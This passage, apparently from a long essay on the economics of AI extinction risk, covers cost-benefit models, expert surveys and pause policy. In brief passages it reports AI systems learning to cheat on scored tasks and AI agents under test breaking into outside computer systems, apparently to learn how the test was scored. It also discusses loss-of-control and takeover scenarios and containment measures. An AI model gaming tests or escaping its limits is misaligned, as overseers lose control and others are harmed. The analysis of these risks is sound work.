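So their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe depends heavily on a value of life that nobody's behaviour supports. A limit of 8% or 16% might still rule out building the AI, since several of the totals they quote are higher. But a reader who saw only the 0.28% figure would think the decision was easy according to economic theory.

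They also calculate how much people would pay to remove the risk, using a γ of 1. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. Because the economy is growing by 30% a year, this would put them only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, they would give up 25%.

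These sums are what it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk with certainty, which no spending can do. They are therefore upper limits on what prevention could be worth, while Jones's percentages are budgets that allow for the possibility that spending does little to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner infer from these sums that the world spends far too little, and cite an estimate that only about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely risen since then, but their conclusion would hold even after a very large increase if there were useful ways to spend the money.

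AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, for example by designing vaccines, and a fair comparison should count that benefit. Growiec and Prettner agree that it would favour taking the gamble on AI. They think the effect is small because they expect AI to be a far greater danger than asteroids, wars and pandemics combined, and because AI could also make some of these threats worse by helping people design pathogens.

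All these models describe what a planner who represents everyone should do. Growiec and Prettner worry that in practice a few political leaders and company executives may decide. They think such people are unusually willing to take risks and may also feel that their rivals leave them no choice.

### Waiting for more information

A planner who can't tell whether AI is safe may be able to delay building it, rather than choose between building it now and never building it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which first appeared in 2023. As Jones summarises their result, it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are partly irreversible.

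Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and will cause a permanent loss of 1,000. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45, so it passes an ordinary expected-value test. But if a year's delay would lower the benefit to 95 and show for certain whether the technology was dangerous, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 95, or about 90, because people would adopt it only if it was safe.

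Waiting would be a mistake if people could reverse the harm after losing only 20, because adopting the technology at once would then be worth 94. It would also be a mistake if they learned nothing in the meantime, because they would face the same 5% risk a year later with a smaller benefit, and the expected value would fall to about 40.

Extinction is irreversible, so the argument for delaying AI depends on how much people would learn during the delay and how soon. Researchers might learn a lot by testing less powerful systems, but they might learn very little if the danger appeared only in systems powerful enough to take over. In Jones's first model, the annual risk never changes and nobody learns anything while the AI is running. Jones notes, however, that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can't go any lower.

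### Prevention without counting future generations

Jones's baseline supports a large budget for preventing extinction even though it gives no weight to people who might otherwise live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people now alive, already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

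Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% a decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. Each American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

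If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, cutting this risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would be worth $14,200 to each American and nearly $5 trillion to the country. Even if people would pay only a tenth of that, a $100 billion programme would be worth far more than it cost if it worked.

The risk estimates are one person's judgements, and Shulman and Thornley call the one for AI the most speculative. Leaving AI out would reduce each American's estimated risk for the decade to about 0.45%. That would still be enough to make large programmes worthwhile, so their general case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on concern about AI, although the case for spending on AI safety does.

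They prefer this argument to the one from future generations partly because many people don't accept that it would be a terrible loss if those generations never existed. They also think the argument from future generations would justify too much. A government that gave full weight to Kent's 10¹⁷ future people should be willing to make people alive today suffer enormously for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that.

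In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing AI extinction risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5% if the calculation includes one future population the size of today's. Extending his calculation to ten such populations would raise the share to about 49%, and a hundred would raise it to about 68%. Half the initial risk would remain however much people spent.

Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight. It would mainly leave out projects that do little for people now alive, such as refuges to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. They suggest that people who care about the distant future should try to persuade others to pay for these projects, and that governments should fund them as far as the public is willing. This division seems sensible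 because a refuge costs far less than half of GDP and most of the other measures would be worth taking anyway.

Concern for future generations has a less predictable effect on whether to build the AI at all. In Jones's single gamble with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen them, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a vast number of future people would then live longer.

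To show that this doesn't depend on population growth, Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and the future isn't discounted. Doubling their lifespans to 200 years would double total welfare, so it would be worth a 50% risk of extinction. But this assumes that people would never find another way to live that long. Suppose they would find one a century later, and humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years. The gamble would then bring longer lives for only one extra century out of 100, and the acceptable risk would drop from 50% to about 0.5%.

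## AI's observed effects and its disputed probabilities

The economic models take the probability of an AI catastrophe as an input, but nobody has measured that probability. AI's everyday effects are easier to study because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained to predict text.

### What everyday use shows

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Most of their messages were unrelated to work. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) reports that 55% of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2025, up from 45% a year earlier, but that workers used it for less than 6% of their working hours. Use was growing quickly, so these figures are probably too low for late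 2026.

Many people use chatbots for free, so much of the benefit doesn't show up in economic output. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million users. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 85% of chatbot users found them at least somewhat helpful.

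AI's effect on productivity depends on the job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among novices. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and some without. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Newer tools may well have reversed the slowdown, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust people's own impressions of how much AI helps them.

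AI's gains on single tasks had not led to much change across whole workplaces by the end of 2024. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, and any average effect on pay or hours was smaller than 1%.

Young Americans may have fared worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to compare jobs by how much of the work AI could do. By mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady. The decline also appeared when they compared workers within the same firm, so a general slump in technology companies is a less likely explanation. But the decline began around the time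 interest rates rose, and payroll records can't show why a firm stopped hiring.

AI has also done harm. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues. Most of the security alerts that the firm Netskope analysed came from workers leaking confidential files by pasting them into chatbots, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Other harms are harder to count. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that each week 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nobody knows how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.

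We can still estimate a rough break-even probability. At $14.2 million per statistical life, $97 billion a year is worth about 6,800 American lives. Bick and his colleagues thought AI might also have raised American productivity by up to 1.3%, or about $390 billion a year, worth another 27,000 lives. If those were the only effects and the catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the benefits would justify a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000.

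### Why the record says little about stronger systems

That calculation combines the benefits of existing systems with a catastrophe that hardly anyone expects those systems to cause. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. But he also says "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. These statements are consistent because his forecast is about systems that companies haven't built yet.

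ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so widely used chatbots have an accident-free record of about four years. At 95% confidence, four years without an accident rule out only a yearly risk above 53%. Systems that could take over most of the work of running an economy, or of building their own successors, have no operating record.

A longer record wouldn't solve the problem if the danger begins only at some level of ability. A system that can't break into a computer network will never do so, whatever its goals are, so we can learn little from its good behaviour about one that could. Years in which people could easily correct a system or switch it off are also weak evidence of how it would act without supervision.

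Researchers can learn from weaker AI systems, as they did from early collisions at RHIC. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that research on existing systems can identify particular ways for AI to fail. An engineer may find, for example, that a system trained to score well on a task learns to cheat instead. For such a failure to cause extinction, it would also have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and the survivors would have to fail to recover, and evidence for one of these steps isn't evidence for the others.

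The same gap exists between AI's observed and predicted benefits. A chatbot that saves office workers 3% of their time doesn't prove that a later system will cure cancer or raise growth to 10% a year, as Jones's models assume.

### What the surveys asked

Without a useful record to estimate from, people who want a probability have mostly asked experts. The largest regular survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but had collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them.

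Respondents to the main question estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16% for the same question in the 2023 round.

The median doubled while the mean barely moved, probably because people tend to answer in round numbers. In the latest round, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if a few more had answered 5%. The mean, which is the figure to use in expected-value calculations, is higher than the median because 26% of respondents answered 25% or more.

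AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the question, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the version limited to the next hundred years and 10% for a version that asked only about people losing control of AI. The second figure should have been no higher than the answer to the general question, which also covered catastrophes with other causes. The respondents' forecasts of progress are even less consistent. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect an even chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098.

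Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the way an earlier round asked about extinction encouraged alarm. Worried researchers may also be more likely to reply. But the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions gave an average of 18%, so even if the rest of the 19,874 had all said zero, the mean would still be 1.4%. A poor response rate therefore can't explain the whole result, although the people who did reply could all be wrong.

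Forecasters who aren't AI researchers give much lower probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Excluding answers of exactly zero and the most extreme tenth of the rest, individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The institute then tried to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to discuss the risk for two months. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, so neither side had persuaded the other.

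| Group | Event | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% median, 18% mean |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% median, 16% mean |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% median |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% median |
| Worried participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% median |
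| Sceptical participants, 2023 | The same | 0.12% median |

The institute's more recent panel of AI experts mostly forecasts progress rather than extinction, but its members disagree about that too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median panellist expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In 2025, a quarter of the panel put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

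Some of the highest estimates come from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), OpenAI's Marcus Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neither is a typical employee, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews whose makers admit they approached their own contacts and ended up with too many people from safety teams.

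Asking AI models doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their typical answer matched the researchers' latest median. The match is hardly independent evidence, because language models learn from what people write, including articles about these surveys.

### Are the probabilities good for anything?

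Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability.

1. Count similar events in the past, as a car insurer does. AI that could cause extinction has no close precedent, and people who pick different comparisons get completely different answers.
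2. Derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. Nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or how society will respond.
3. Trust the judgement of skilled forecasters. This is all that remains for AI, and they regard the results as guesses that look more precise than they are.

Good forecasters have shown their skill on questions such as who will win an election, where they soon find out whether they were right. That skill may not carry over to very rare events, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize mistakes about them. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives probability p to an event that doesn't happen loses p² points. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million therefore usually loses 0.0001 points, while someone who says 50% about a coin toss loses 0.25, which is 2,500 times as much.

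Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a percentage, the median was a few percent, but when it let another group answer in odds and showed them examples of rare events, the median was below one in a million. Experts may be less easily swayed, but anyone who uses "1%" to mean "very unlikely" could be overstating the risk by a factor of thousands.

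Narayanan and Kapoor also object to strict limits on AI on political grounds. They think a democratic government shouldn't restrict what people may build and use on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid assuming a probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost the United States $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Valued at $14.2 million each, 340 million lives are worth about $4.8 quadrillion, so the rule would be worth its cost if the risk were at least 1 in 48,000. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the rule wouldn't work.

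Distrusting the surveys also isn't enough reason to treat the risk as negligible. Someone who gives the researchers' 10% only a 1 in 20 chance of being right, and otherwise sees no danger, should still put the risk at 0.5%. The same adjustment for model error raised the collider estimates. But the 1 in 20 is also a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it has no better basis than the 10%.

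### Is this Pascal's mugging?

If the estimates are anywhere near right, an AI catastrophe is too likely for concern about it to be dismissed as another case of Pascal's mugging, as some people do. Pascal gave his mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, while even the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800. People buy insurance against events less likely than that. The expected harm is large even without counting vast future populations, since 0.12% of the 8 billion people alive now is almost 10 million expected deaths.

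The argument for reducing AI risk can become Pascalian in other ways. One donor or researcher may have only a minute chance of preventing extinction, though one vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, and one seat belt in a large country is very unlikely to save a life. The claim that any reduction in AI risk, however tiny, matters more than every other cause is much closer to fanaticism, because it relies on the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

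A more serious worry is that the estimates are whole percentages because of how people answer surveys. If the true risk were one in a billion, people would be wrong to treat it like a house fire because experts had called it 1%. So the reply to the Pascal comparison depends on the estimates being roughly right, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, as saying that 10% within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate" but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Both remarks could be true, in which case a government has reason to take the risk seriously but little reason to prefer an estimate of 10% to one of 1%.

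### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people learning to use them. Factory owners had electric motors for about forty years before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. If AI spreads at a similar speed, people will have time to notice problems and fix them.

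Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone would let a system seize power. A company can limit what its AI may access, monitor the system and require a person to approve important actions, even without fully understanding the system's goals. Firms in dangerous industries already have to prove that new equipment is safe before they use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the law and market pressure to require the same for AI.

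The Danish records and the small share of working hours that people spent using AI in 2025 support this view. But hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within three years, and AI systems, unlike electric motors, can help design their successors. The 2026 AI Impacts results show that, over eight years of surveys, the year by which respondents saw an even chance of machines that can do every task moved from 2061 to 2042.

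Slow adoption also protects people only from dangers that come from adoption. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside computer systems while companies were testing the agents. People who already feared a loss of control saw this as an early version of what they had predicted. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains the connection. An agent can do something harmful or illegal while pursuing a goal a person gave it, even before it goes on sale.

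A sceptic can read the same events as ordinary security failures. People detected the attacks and stopped them, and companies can respond with better barriers and fewer permissions, as they did after earlier kinds of hacking. SMARTmania reports that in the largest incident, investigators found the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The sceptic will see no bid for power in that, though someone more worried will note that a trivial goal was enough to cause an attack. The events are good evidence that test environments don't reliably contain AI agents, but not that humanity would fail to contain something far more capable.

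### What could change the estimates

Bayes's theorem shows how an incident can raise both groups' estimates of the risk without resolving their disagreement. Suppose the incident is ten times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the worried group's from 20% to about 71%. If the sceptics instead think the incident is equally likely in either world, their estimate would not change.

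Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has changed his mind and now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But an expert's change of mind is only useful to others if they can check the evidence behind it.

Estimating the chance of each step toward a catastrophe separately may help. Suppose there are five steps, such as a dangerous failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it, a worldwide disaster and a failure to recover. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%, and at 20% each, 0.03%. So people who disagree only moderately about each step can differ as much overall as the groups in the surveys. As with event trees, though, one cause could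 set off several steps at once, and the list may leave out other routes to catastrophe.

Evidence about several of these steps could arrive before any catastrophe. The estimates should fall if more capable agents stay within their limits even when they could easily escape, or if researchers learn to detect hidden goals and show that the method works on systems whose hidden goals are already known. They should rise if agents escape more often despite better barriers, or if AI speeds up AI research so much that testers can't keep up. None of this evidence would directly test the last step. Rosenberg and his colleagues looked for questions that could be answered within a few years and would bring the two sides closer together, and found that even the best would close only a small part of the gap.

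### Precaution against catastrophe

When experts disagree this much, some legal scholars prefer not to rely on their estimates. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk, although nobody knows how large it is. They base this on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious and irreversible harm.

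The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the general version of this principle is close to incoherent. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005), he points out that every option carries risks, including regulation. A strict limit on AI might delay a vaccine, and if any possible harm is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids the limit too. He prefers to estimate costs and benefits, even roughly.

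But Sunstein makes an exception where regulators can't assign probabilities, and suggests that they might then do well to follow maximin and avoid the worst case. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he develops this into a narrower principle for catastrophes. He argues that governments should take the expected harm from unlikely disasters seriously, and may pay extra for protection, as people do for insurance. They may also act against the worst case when its probability is unknown, provided they consider the precaution's cost and any new dangers it would create.

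If nobody can justify any probability of extinction from AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor first argue, then Sunstein would consider using maximin, which may require more caution than the surveys do. To avoid this conclusion, they need to show that the risk is too speculative to count at all, or that strict rules could cause a disaster of their own. On the second point, they argue that keeping AI in the hands of a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

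The table compares a $10 billion safety rule with a long pause on more powerful systems that would cost the United States $1 trillion in delayed benefits. Each policy is assumed to cut the risk by a tenth. For simplicity, the table treats every estimate as the chance that all Americans will die in the period the policy affects.

| Estimated risk | Value of cutting it by a tenth | $10 billion rule | $1 trillion pause |
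|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (AI researchers) | $48 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 3% (tournament's AI experts) | $14 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $1.8 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 0.12% (sceptics) | $0.6 trillion | Worth it | Not worth it |

On these assumptions, the pause is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.2%. Under maximin, the government would choose the pause without estimating the risk, because losing $1 trillion is far better than extinction. But if a pause in one country could let a less careful developer take the lead, the worst case is extinction with or without the pause, so the government needs probabilities to decide. How much the pause would reduce the risk matters as much as the risk itself. If it cut the risk by just a hundredth, the risk would have to be above 2% for the pause to be worth its cost.

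### McGinnis and the benefits we can count on

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and its worst risks are speculative, so the benefits should outweigh the risks. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he opposed attempts to ban advanced AI partly because governments couldn't verify that everyone was obeying. He also hoped better AI would help people foresee and prevent other catastrophes.

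Expected value already gives less weight to a harm that depends on a long chain of guesses, which is reasonable. Giving the benefit a bonus for being certain would count the same uncertainty twice, and would lead the homeowner in Broome's example not to buy a fire extinguisher.

The certain benefits of AI come from systems people already have, which would remain available during a pause on more powerful ones. A pause would delay new medicines and faster growth, but these are forecasts, like the risk of extinction, and often depend on the same leap in ability that makes people worry about that risk. If the danger is speculative because it requires superhuman AI, any cures that require it are speculative too.

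Still, a delay could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. To make up for them, the delay would have to lower the chance of killing 8 billion people by about 1 in 13,000. That is less than a thousandth of the risk if the risk is 10%, and about a sixteenth if it is 0.12%. McGinnis's conclusion is therefore right for someone who believes the lower figure and doubts that a delay would achieve much, but it doesn't follow from the certainty of the benefits alone.

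### Policies that both sides could accept

The $10 billion rule is worth its cost on every row of the table, so people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of nearly a hundred could still agree to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for policies like this, which make sense under a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They favour making society more resilient, for example by requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against hacking and new diseases. McGinnis, too, wanted governments to fund research on making AI friendly to people, which he preferred to a ban.

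AI researchers are divided in much the same way. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research. When asked how fast AI should develop over the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose the current pace.

Tighter security for AI agents under test should also be easy to agree on. A company that gives agents only the access they need, and pays outsiders to look for gaps in the barriers, protects others from ordinary break-ins as well as from anything worse. Better tests of what a new system can do would help sceptics, who could cite the results if the danger turned out to be small.

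Preparing for a slowdown without starting one is a harder case. Information Age reports that more than 1,250 AI researchers have signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world doesn't yet have the technical tools or institutions to slow development deliberately. Ways to verify that rivals had also paused would answer part of McGinnis's objection to bans. A sceptic might fear that governments would use such powers too readily, so legislators would need to specify what evidence could trigger a pause and when it would end.

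Agreement on an actual pause is much less likely. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. Public support doesn't show that a pause would work, and Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to restricting people on the basis of a disputed probability.

Existing chatbots are probably worth having, as long as Hubinger is right that their risk is low. Whether to build much more powerful systems is a separate decision. On most of the estimates above, delaying them would be better than building them as fast as possible if the delay removed even a tenth of the risk. Delay would be the wrong choice if the risk were well below 0.2%, if researchers learned little in the meantime, or if less careful developers went ahead.
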